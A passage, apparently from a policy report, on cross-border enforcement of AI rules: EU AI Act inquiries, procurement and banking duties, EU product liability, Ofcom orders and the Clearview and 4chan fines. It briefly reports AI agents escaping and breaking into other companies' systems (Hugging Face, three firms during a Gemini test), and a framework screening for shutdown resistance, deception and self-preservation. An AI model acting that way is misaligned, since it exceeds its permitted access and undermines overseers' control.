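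This is more enforcement than Leicht's essay might suggest, but it does not refute his prediction, which concerns burdensome enforcement. Answering questions is a small burden for a large developer. The first letters were even titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than that. A formal case, an order to change a model or a large fine would test the prediction much better, but the Commission had taken none of these steps by early December. According to Bloomberg, the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic risk worsening relations with the United States.

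The EU has enforced other technology laws despite the risk of American retaliation. The Commission fined Apple, Meta, X and Google while American officials threatened tariffs, and it did not withdraw the fines after the United States responded with visa bans and announced a trade investigation. Leicht is right that American companies can get help from their government, but he seems to overestimate how often that help makes the EU give way. So far it has mainly caused delay.

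AI may still be different because Europe depends on American developers for access to their models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report, says that American export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model for months. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A competition regulator can use documents and public search results to fine Google, but the AI Office needs access to the model itself. The United States could therefore obstruct a case over AI safety without threatening tariffs.

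The Office's shortage of staff also supports Leicht's argument. The same report puts its staff at about 125, below the 140 reported earlier. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament said this was nowhere near enough. If enforcement stays mild, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the Commission feared Washington or lacked staff.

Leicht was only half right about public attention. It has made American officials more alert to foreign rules, as he expected, but it has also increased demand for enforcement in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since proposed talks with the main developers about slowing AI's growth. A commissioner who dropped a case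 now would have to explain that decision to Europeans who have read about these incidents.

There is little sign that European rules set back AI safety in the United States. Jordamøn reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared compulsory testing to the approval of new drugs when the White House was considering it after the Mythos announcement. The June order made the review voluntary, but Trump's officials had moved towards testing while the EU prepared to enforce its own rules. A dangerous American model seems to have mattered more to them than any association of safety rules with Europe. Leicht could reply that American safety laws would be stronger without that association, and the evidence cannot rule this out.

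His warning applies best to small countries such as Chile, which would suffer American retaliation themselves while people elsewhere got most of the benefit of their safety requirements.

Schwab and colleagues give two replies to Leicht. The first is that middle powers have already made the change he recommends, because most of the rules they have enacted cover how people use AI rather than how developers build it. This is more a concession than a rebuttal, since it shows that few of these governments ever tried to use the leverage Leicht wants them to give up.

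Their other reply is that governments can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. A legislature could give its testing institute the power to act on what it finds, or name a body to detect breaches of an existing prohibition. This is convincing where the law binds hospitals, banks and other organisations inside the country, but less so for foreign developers. Parliament might need only a single clause to let the UK's AI Security Institute order changes to a model, but American developers could then stop voluntarily submitting their models and ask Washington to object. Dubai's international financial centre avoided that kind of dispute when, in 2026, it added a certification scheme to the conditions it had set in 2023 for companies using AI within its territory.

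## Duties on buyers, deployers and sellers inside the country

A government with little power over a developer in California can still tell its own hospitals, banks and ministries what to check before they use an AI product. In the earlier example, Chile would place the duty on the hospital. The hospital would write that duty into its contract with the Canadian software firm, which would need a matching promise from the developer. If the developer broke that promise, the Canadian firm could sue or change supplier, but Chile's regulator could act only against the hospital.

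### Governments as customers

Japan attaches conditions to its government's purchases of generative AI. Its Digital Agency, which leads the government's digital policy, published a guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. According to CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use*, the June 2026 revision added stronger oversight and new procedures for high-risk projects. The revision took effect on 1 September.

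Ministries apply the guideline through check sheets when they buy. Schwab and colleagues report that the sheets require testing and proof of conformity before release and again after any major update to the model. The second check is useful because a developer can change a model on its own servers while the customer's software stays the same. The guideline also covers incident reporting by suppliers.

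A developer that refuses these terms loses only the sale. The ministry can do without that developer only if it has an alternative. *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026), a software vendor's commentary, notes that the checklist treats the ability to replace the model later as a baseline requirement.

Japan identifies high-risk projects by how officials will use the system. According to the OECD, the criteria are who will use it, the type of work, whether it involves confidential or personal data, and whether staff judge the output. A ministry's project to summarise meetings would probably get a low risk rating, even if the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

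The Australian state of New South Wales asks more about the model itself. State agencies must use its AI Assessment Framework whenever they buy, build or use AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, agencies must consider whether a system would resist being shut down, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. The framework also covers immediate shutdown switches and limits on self-replication. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of an agency's public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The agency would have to rate it high risk, carry out privacy, security and legal reviews, and submit it to an independent committee.

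An agency cannot try the finished chatbot for a few days and find out whether the model deceives its testers. It would need the developer's own test results or access for a specialist, and would have to ask for them in the contract. Few agencies seem to do this. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports an audit in which only one of ten agencies had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts. Agencies had assessed 13 of the 15 projects the auditors reviewed, so most were filling in the assessment framework without requiring suppliers to answer its questions.

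### Banks and essential services

A bank needs a licence, so its supervisor can make demands that a ministry could not make of the general public. In a 2026 guidance note, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates used this power to require licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. If a developer refuses the review, the bank has to find another supplier or explain itself to the supervisor. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the guidance works like a statute, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

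Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in other countries. The five financial documents in their study contain 21 provisions. None are statutory, but they class 15 as enforceable, which they attribute to supervisors' existing relationships with banks. A supervisor already has the bank on its register and can raise the matter at their next meeting without waiting for a legislature.

That count measures what supervisors could do, since the study classes a recommendation as enforceable when the body that issued it has enforcement powers. It does not show that any supervisor has penalised a bank over an AI model. South Korea's 2026 guidelines for the financial sector include provisions in the enforceable class, yet the study also describes the guidelines as voluntary. They ask financial companies to report at once if an AI incident that could threaten the wider system has happened or may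 happen, but set no penalty for failing to report. A bank could report a fault inside the developer's model only if it noticed the effects or the developer told it.

Sector-specific rules rarely apply to the model itself. Of the 97 such provisions in the study, 25 fall on providers, and only four of those call for the general-purpose model to be evaluated. Three of the four are in Singapore's health guidance and one is in a British competition review, and none is enforceable. The enforceable provisions all concern systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

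The EU has gone further with technology suppliers. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies to include certain terms in their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the financial company and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier, and must include a plan for leaving. A financial company that cannot get these terms has to use another supplier for that function.

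European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial sector and oversee it directly. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within twelve months, or financial companies will not be allowed to use it. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. If they designated a frontier developer, it would have to set up a European subsidiary or lose its European bank customers. But DORA covers outages, security and continuity of service, so an inspector could check whether the model is protected against theft but would have no clear reason to ask whether it could help someone make a weapon.

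The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive puts a similar but weaker duty on hospitals, power companies and other essential services. They must manage security risks from their direct suppliers. The Portuguese hospital's direct supplier is the Canadian software firm, and the developer is one contract further away.

### Duties on organisations that use AI

Deployer duties also apply to organisations that are neither public bodies nor banks. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its records. If the organisation suspects a serious danger, it must stop using the system and inform the provider. The EU has postponed these duties, which will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from December 2027.

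Article 25 of the Act also requires the company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, which must give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppose a Spanish company builds a credit-scoring system on the Californian model. If the model's developer refuses to sign, the Spanish company cannot comply and will probably have to choose another model. The bank that planned to use the system also faces a delay or a higher price.

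Under the certification scheme at Dubai's international financial centre, the data protection commissioner can accredit outside organisations to check how companies use AI. A company that can't get enough information from its supplier to satisfy the certifier may have to give up the product. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found rely on self-assessment instead.

Duties on deployers work best when the deployer can comply without help. A Chilean expert told the researchers about a recommendation from the national consumer agency on openness about AI. Companies resisted it at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. A shop can add that disclosure to its website in an afternoon, but it cannot find out what was in a model's training data.

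### One injured patient and several possible defendants

Liability gives sellers a financial reason to ask questions that no regulator requires them to ask. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

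The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that go on the EU market or into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a Lisbon company imports the Canadian firm's software in January 2027 and sells it to the Portuguese hospital. The software recommends a drug to which a patient is allergic, although the allergy is in the patient's record. The doctor misses the error, and the patient suffers injuries worth €300,000. The following companies could be liable:

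| Company | Role | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian software firm | Manufacturer of the product | If the product was defective |
| Californian developer | Manufacturer of a component | If the model was defective and made the product defective |
| Lisbon company | Importer | If a manufacturer of the defective product or component is outside the EU |
| A manufacturer's agent in the EU | Authorised representative | In the same case as the importer |
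| A firm that stores and dispatches the product | Fulfilment service provider | Only if the EU has no importer or authorised representative |
| Any other seller | Distributor | Only if the patient cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the seller fails within a month to name one or its own supplier |

An online marketplace can be liable on the same terms as a distributor if it lets consumers buy from traders and meets certain other conditions. The first four companies in the table are each liable for the full €300,000, so the patient can claim it all from the Lisbon importer without first suing in Canada or California. The importer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturers, though collecting from a company abroad is difficult. An importer that understands this risk will want test results, insurance and a promise of repayment before it agrees to sell the product.

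The chain is weaker for software that customers buy online. If the Canadian firm sold directly to the hospital, there might be no importer. Fulfilment service providers do things like storing, packing and posting goods, so that category hardly fits a program that runs on a distant server. The patient might then have nobody in the EU to sue under the Directive except an authorised representative, which the Directive defines as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer. That definition seems wide enough to include the representatives that foreign developers must appoint under the AI Act, though no court has decided the point. If it does include them, those representatives could have to pay damages, a financial risk that the AI Act's own fines do not create for them.

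The Directive also helps the patient prove the claim. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant may rebut these presumptions. The Lisbon importer probably holds no training records, so a patient who needs them has a reason to sue the developer as well.

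The developer can defend itself by arguing that the fault lay in the Canadian firm's design, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If another company substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control, that company counts as a manufacturer too. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model for free is not liable under it, but a company that sells a product built on that model is.

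Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the patient, but they have more freedom to divide the cost among themselves. The Directive expressly upholds an agreement not to seek repayment from the maker of a software component, but only if that maker was a small business. National law determines whether a frontier developer can impose the same term on the Canadian firm. If it can, the smaller company may have to pay for a defect in a model it could not inspect.

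Many harms from AI fall outside the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. People cannot claim under it for a loan wrongly refused because of a model's output, for discrimination or for false statements. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. A European in his position would need another law, unless the episode had caused medically recognised harm. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for damage they suffer, so Hugging Face could not have used the Directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

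Compensation is also poorly suited to some disasters. If a model's defect helped a criminal kill people, the criminal's role would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But a large enough attack could cause more damage than the manufacturer could pay for, and Tran argues that the worst cases could overwhelm any single state.

### Cutting off a service

A government can also order domestic companies to stop helping a foreign service that breaks the rules. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A service restriction order (section 144) requires companies that support the service, such as payment firms and advertisers, to withdraw. An access restriction order (section 146) requires companies that people use to reach the service, such as internet providers and app stores, to restrict access. Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only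 if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would be unlikely to prevent it. The court must be satisfied that the legal grounds exist, and it can make interim orders in urgent cases.

By early December 2026 Ofcom did not appear to have obtained either kind of order. Linklaters (2026) reports that Ofcom had threatened to seek one against the forum 4chan. Ofcom came closer in May 2026, when it fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000 and began preparing a court application. The suicide forum then closed a gap in its block on British visitors, although people could still get round the block by disguising their location.

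In July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not go to court. The Act requires a continuing breach, and after the forum's change Ofcom could not identify any further step that would keep British users out without affecting users elsewhere. The unpaid fine was not enough on its own to go to court, and the Act does not allow a conditional order that would take effect if the forum lifted its block. LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum* reports that charities and bereaved families condemned the decision, which came 468 days after the investigation began.

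The possibility of an order may still have helped bring about the block, since the forum made its last change after Ofcom warned it of the application. Search engines also removed links to the forum after the investigation, without a court order. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* reports that seven other harmful sites blocked British visitors after contact with its staff. A foreign site can avoid the Act's requirements by withdrawing from the country, as Civitai did.

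Ofcom considered the same powers against X during the Grok investigation. In January 2026 its officials said they could ask a court to block X but would have to meet a high threshold (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table*). A block would have cut millions of people off from a social network to stop one of its features.

Orders like these would work against a chatbot with its own app and paying subscribers in the UK, but they would do much less about a model inside another company's product. The hospital's computers connect to the Canadian firm, whose servers contact the model from abroad, so the product would keep working even if British internet providers blocked the developer's website. The Act also does not require models to be tested for dangerous abilities. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, notes that ministers already have powers to bring AI-generated illegal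 content within the Act, but a rule made under those powers would still cover only content.

### How much pressure reaches the developer

A buyer's influence depends on how much the developer would lose by refusing. The invented developer from earlier makes €54 million a year in profit from Chile. A Chilean hospital that pays it €100,000 a year contributes about €30,000 of that profit, so the developer would not run a €50,000 test for that hospital alone. If all of Chile's public bodies bought together and made up a fifth of the developer's Chilean business, they would bring in €10.8 million a year in profit. The developer might then agree to €2 million of extra testing, but it still would not make a €400 million change to the model.

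Joint buying also reduces buyers' costs. If 200 hospitals each spent €50,000 examining the same model, they would spend €10 million on largely the same work. A health ministry that examined it once for €1 million could share the results with all of them. Without such an arrangement, large banks can afford to comply, but small clinics may give up useful products or buy them secretly. Domestic companies are the first to pay for these checks, even when the danger comes from a decision a developer made in California.

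Even a powerful buyer has trouble checking what it receives. It can demand a report on the training data, but will usually have to trust the developer's account. Contracts could give an independent tester access to the model, as DORA's audit terms do for security. A buyer also has little reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly harm other people. A hospital will care whether a model confuses two drugs, and much less whether a stranger could use the same model to design a toxin. For these dangers, the government has to write the condition itself and apply it to enough buyers that the developer has a reason to meet it.

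These measures are a less obvious target for American opposition than a fine on an American developer, because the legal duty falls on a local hospital or bank and the American company remains free not to sell. American officials would also find some of the measures hard to oppose in principle. Their own government sets conditions for the models it buys, American bank supervisors expect banks to check their technology suppliers, and American courts hold manufacturers strictly liable for many defective products.

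The US government has nevertheless objected to such measures. In its 2025 list of foreign trade barriers, the US Trade Representative complained about the security certification that South Korea requires for cloud services sold to public bodies. Smith describes a perception in American politics that British and European online safety laws reach too far beyond their borders, and an order to block an American service would probably strengthen it. The American position on AI conditions in banking, deployer duties and product liability is less clear. A lack of public complaints would not prove that officials accept such rules, because they can object in private, as they did in their letter about the Code of Practice.

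The risk of retaliation probably depends more on a measure's effect than on whom it formally binds. If Chile required its hospitals to obtain the same test results from every supplier, an American developer could provide the results and keep its customers. But if the requirement in practice excluded every American model, USTR could call it an unreasonable burden on American commerce, even though it legally bound only Chilean hospitals.

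## Collecting fines and enforcing orders across borders

When a foreign company refuses to pay a fine, the regulator needs a court with power over the company's assets. European and British courts have that power over assets in their own countries. American courts generally will not collect another government's fine, so a regulator that finds no assets in its own country has few ways to get paid.

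### From decision to payment

Suppose the European Commission fines the hypothetical developer €1.8 billion, the most the AI Act allows for a company of its size. The developer has a subsidiary in Dublin, and European customers pay it €12 billion a year. It can appeal, but under the EU treaties the fine remains enforceable unless the court suspends it. Companies that appeal usually pay provisionally or give the Commission a bank guarantee. If the developer did neither, the Commission could take its decision to Ireland or any other member state where the developer has assets. The authorities there would check only that the document was genuine, and the courts would then enforce it like one of their own judgments.

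Those courts could freeze the developer's bank accounts, seize its shares in the subsidiary, and make the subsidiary or European customers hand over money they owe the developer. The subsidiary is a separate company, so its own property might be safe unless the Commission had fined it too. But European sales bring in €1.8 billion about every eight weeks, so the developer could not stay in the market for long and keep the money out of the courts' reach.

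Fines from national regulators can take much longer to collect. Ireland's data protection regulator supervises many American technology companies because their European subsidiaries are in Dublin. An Irish court must confirm each of its fines before the company has to pay. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. Appeals and court delays probably explain most of the gap, since these companies have plenty of assets in Ireland. Delay still reduces the real cost of a fine. If a company can earn 5 per cent a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, paying €100 million four years late is equivalent to paying about €82 million on time.

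A small developer might have a free chatbot that Europeans can use but no office, staff, bank account or paying customers in Europe. The AI Act would apply to it, and the Commission could fine it up to €15 million. An Irish court would enforce that decision as readily as the first one, but the developer would have no assets in Ireland to seize.

The law firm Katten describes how the British regulator Ofcom can try to enforce the Online Safety Act against a company like this. Ofcom can sue for the fine in the English courts and seize any British assets. Some breaches of the Act are crimes, so Ofcom could seek help under a legal-assistance treaty, and an executive who visited Britain might risk arrest. It could also ask a foreign court to recognise an English judgment under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention. The convention excludes administrative matters, which probably rules out a regulator's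 fine, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### Why American courts do not collect foreign fines

American judges have long refused to enforce other countries' punishments. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and judges apply a similar rule to foreign taxes. A fine is an exercise of state power, which a state holds only within its own borders. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) the Supreme Court held that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to compensate an injured person. A regulator's fine on a developer is penal under that test.

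Most American states have also adopted one of two model laws on foreign money judgments, written in 1962 and 2005. Both exclude taxes, fines and other penalties. They do not forbid courts to enforce foreign fines, but a regulator trying to collect one must rely on older case law, which includes the rule against enforcing them. British judges likewise refuse to enforce American penalties. In *United States v. Inkley*, the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce an American judgment over a forfeited bail bond.

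An injured person has a much better chance of collecting. Suppose the Portuguese patient in the earlier example wins €300,000 from the Californian developer in a Lisbon court. The patient can ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment and, if it does, collect the money as if an American court had awarded it. The developer cannot reargue the whole case. The court must refuse recognition if Portugal's legal system does not provide impartial courts and due process (basic fairness), or if the Lisbon court had no jurisdiction over the developer. It may also refuse for reasons such as fraud, too little notice of the case, or conflict with American public policy. Jurisdiction would be the developer's best argument if it had sold only to the Canadian software firm and had never done business in Portugal.

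A large award can pass this test if it protects a private right. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered a French award of €2 million against a San Francisco art publisher who had repeatedly broken a copyright order. The court held that the award was not a penalty, because it served to protect the copyright owner, who would receive the money.

Public policy has mattered most in cases about speech. American courts have refused to enforce British libel judgments that conflicted with the First Amendment, and Congress made this the rule for foreign defamation judgments in the SPEECH Act of 2010. A foreign order that stopped a model from answering lawful political questions would meet the same objection. Most safety duties would not, but a duty to publish reports might. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they moderate categories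 such as hate speech. A developer might similarly resist a duty to report on "harmful manipulation". The First Amendment would seldom decide whether a regulator could collect a fine, because the rule against enforcing foreign penalties applies whether or not the fine concerns speech.

### Clearview AI

The New York company Clearview AI has collected more than 60 billion images from the internet and sells a service, mainly to police, that searches them for a matching face. Data protection authorities in four EU countries have fined it nearly €100 million, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview has not paid.

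| Country | Fine | Year | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order | 2022 and 2023 | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued | 2024 | Unpaid, according to noyb |
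| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022 | Under appeal |

Clearview has no establishment in the EU. It also never appointed the EU representative that data protection law requires, as Vlačihová points out in *60 miliard tváří*. It did not object to the Dutch fine and so lost its right to appeal, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*. The Dutch authority still had no obvious way to collect the fine.

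The Dutch authority also warned Dutch companies that they may not use Clearview's service. Regulators can enforce such a ban because the users are local. Sweden's regulator had already fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. Such bans protect people from searches by local organisations, but Clearview still has their photographs and can sell searches to police elsewhere.

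Clearview did contest its fine in the UK, and the case has tested how far data protection law reaches. The law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. A tribunal ruled for Clearview in 2023 because its customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator, finding that the law covered Clearview because its customers used the service to identify people and analyse their behaviour.

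Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and says the regulator's order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replied that serving foreign police does not exempt a company from British law, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, notes that the appeal concerns the reach of both the EU and UK versions of the law. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

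Even if the regulator wins, the case is due to return to the lower tribunal, and the regulator would still have to collect the money from a company with little or nothing in Britain. A win would be more useful against other companies, such as an AI developer that gathers British people's photographs or posts and has a London office. That developer could no longer hope to fall outside the law, and it has assets that a court could seize.

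In October 2025 noyb tried a different approach and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. A prosecution could make Clearview's executives personally liable and might send them to prison. An executive who stayed in the United States would be fairly safe, since extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. But an arrest warrant would make travel to Europe risky, even if the company kept its money in New York.

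Americans have obtained more from Clearview than European regulators have. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It later settled a group of private lawsuits by giving the plaintiffs a claim on 23 per cent of the company's value, because it could not afford a large cash payment. Lawyers valued that deal at more than $50 million. Clearview had a reason to negotiate because American courts could have seized its assets. But its shortage of cash suggests that European regulators might not have collected €100 million in full even with the help of American courts.

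### 4chan

The forum 4chan says it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States. It had told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7 per cent of its users, about 1.4 million people, were British. Ofcom relied on those figures in deciding that the Online Safety Act applied. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content, and 4chan refused. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.

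Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000 in March 2026. According to LBC, £450,000 was for failing to check visitors' ages before showing them pornography, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for failing to explain how it would protect users from such content. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with a picture of a cartoon hamster. Biometric Update's *4chan won’t play by UK age check rules* reports that Ofcom's director of enforcement compared the rules to those on unsafe toys, which no company may sell to British children, wherever it is based.

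In August 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, asking the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them (Inside Global Tech, 2025). They relied on their constitutional rights to free speech, silence and freedom from unreasonable searches. They also argued that Ofcom should have delivered some documents through the legal-assistance treaty between the UK and the US (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case and, three days later, told 4chan it was widening its investigation to cover age checks (Mondaq).

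Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Contreras found that Ofcom is part of the British state and therefore immune under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which sets out when people may sue foreign governments in American courts. In his view, the forums could have waited and contested a British judgment if Ofcom ever tried to enforce one in the United States, instead of suing first.

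Both sides have overstated this ruling. Ofcom said the court had acknowledged its right to investigate, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*, but Contreras expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, emphasises Contreras's remarks that American courts generally reject foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties. Those remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other judges, but they restate settled law, and Ofcom would probably lose if it tried to collect. 4chan apparently has not appealed.

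Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover fines if foreign courts blocked collection. Companies had paid only two of the eleven fines imposed under the Act since March 2025. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the non-paying companies had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. By June, Ofcom had imposed almost £5.5 million in fines and could confirm receiving only £55,000, or 1 per cent.

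Unpaid fines are a poor measure of the Act's effect, because companies that comply are not fined. By Byrne's own count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and only four, all Byrne's clients, refused. Some of the others may have ignored Ofcom, but most apparently thought it wiser not to defy it. Byrne also accepts that the UK has a sovereign right to block 4chan and says the company has taken that risk into account. Ofcom could therefore probably keep many British visitors off the site, though it is unlikely to collect the £540,000.

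### Shield laws

Byrne wants Congress to go beyond refusing to enforce foreign orders. The GRANITE Act, before both houses, and the HOMEFRONT Act, before the House of Representatives, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. An American company that received a censorship order could then sue the foreign regulator in federal court. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Legislators in Wyoming have proposed a state version, but a state could not remove Ofcom's immunity, because only federal law governs when someone can sue a foreign government.

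Supporters can point out that Contreras left the forums able to defend themselves in an American court only if Ofcom brings a judgment there, which it may never do. In the meantime the fines remain, and the forums' staff may risk arrest if they visit Britain. A new right to sue would let a company get a court's answer sooner. The main objection is that other countries could do the same to American regulators, which also investigate and fine foreign companies. If the UK removed their immunity in return, a British bank could sue an American agency in London over an order it disliked.

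The effect on AI would depend largely on how the final text defined a censorship order. A demand that a model avoid certain opinions would probably qualify. The Commission's requests for information about how a developer secures its models look very different, but a developer might still argue that they are the first step towards controlling what the model says.

### Why large AI developers are easier to reach

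Frontier developers have much more to lose abroad than Clearview or 4chan, because they have European and British offices, staff who travel, and business customers who pay every month. When the UK's data protection regulator examined how AI models use personal data, it could scrutinise ten of the world's largest developers operating in the country, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic also answered the Commission's questions about their escaped agents. The Irish figures are a better guide than the 4chan case to how fines on such companies will go. A large developer will probably pay after several years of appeals.

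Orders are harder to enforce than fines. The Commission can stop European companies from supplying a model, but an American court is very unlikely to make a developer hand over training records or change a model in California. If the developer refuses, the Commission can only fine it again or threaten to restrict its access to the European market.

The Clearview and 4chan cases are more relevant to small developers and to people who publish open-weight models for free. For these groups, duties on hosts and local users will probably achieve more than further fines that nobody will pay.

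### What regulators can do for one another

Regulators often agree to exchange information, but these agreements are usually not legally binding, and each regulator can share only what its own law allows. In the United States, the SAFE WEB Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, give confidential evidence to foreign agencies and gather evidence for them. The conduct under investigation must resemble something that American consumer law forbids, and this power expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. The FTC could therefore help a European regulator find out whether a developer had lied about its safety tests, but could not collect a fine the regulator imposed.

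Joint investigations have the same limit. The British and Australian data protection regulators began investigating Clearview together in 2020, which spared them some duplicate work, but each had to issue its own decision under its own law. Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to delete its images of Australians and Britain's imposed the £7.5 million fine, but neither gained any power over Clearview's assets in New York.

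Legal-assistance treaties are for criminal cases, so they are of little use for an administrative fine. A prosecutor can use one to obtain documents, question a witness or deliver papers abroad, and each request goes through the other country's government. The US Justice Department can refuse a request that it thinks would harm important American interests, and it might well think that of a case against a leading AI developer.

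Cooperation also depends on politics. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large American technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. The law firm Dechert (2026) reported new tensions between American and European regulators over enforcement cooperation in November 2026. Many governments also lack a reliable way to exchange warnings about AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries share information about risks with each other.

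American authorities can avoid all these problems by acting under their own law. Texas sued Meta under a state law on biometric data, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. In October 2026, 36 state attorneys general settled with General Motors for $220 million over the sale of drivers' data. The FTC and California had already settled cases based on the same facts.

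A foreign regulator could prompt similar cases by publishing its evidence. If the AI Office found that a Californian developer had ignored its own published safety plan, California's attorney general could use that finding under SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. But the attorney general could decline to act, and could not enforce European duties that are not in American law. People in Europe would benefit only if the developer changed the model everywhere.

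### Compensation funds

A patient in Kenya or Chile may be unable to afford a lawsuit in California even if an American court would enforce the result. Tran examines how other industries compensate people across borders and what a similar system for AI might borrow. The options include strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove carelessness, and funds that companies or governments pay into in advance. Tran does not propose a particular design, because the political and economic obstacles to a binding agreement are large.

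Private insurance may be enough for harms with clear victims and measurable losses. Large insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. For rare disasters, Tran uses nuclear power as a model, where governments often pay once private insurance runs out. The nuclear treaties also make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault, so victims know whom to claim against. A nuclear plant has one operator and stays in one place, but many companies may adapt the same AI model. A treaty that always held the developer liable would make claims simpler but would give a hospital, for example, less reason to supervise how its doctors use the model.

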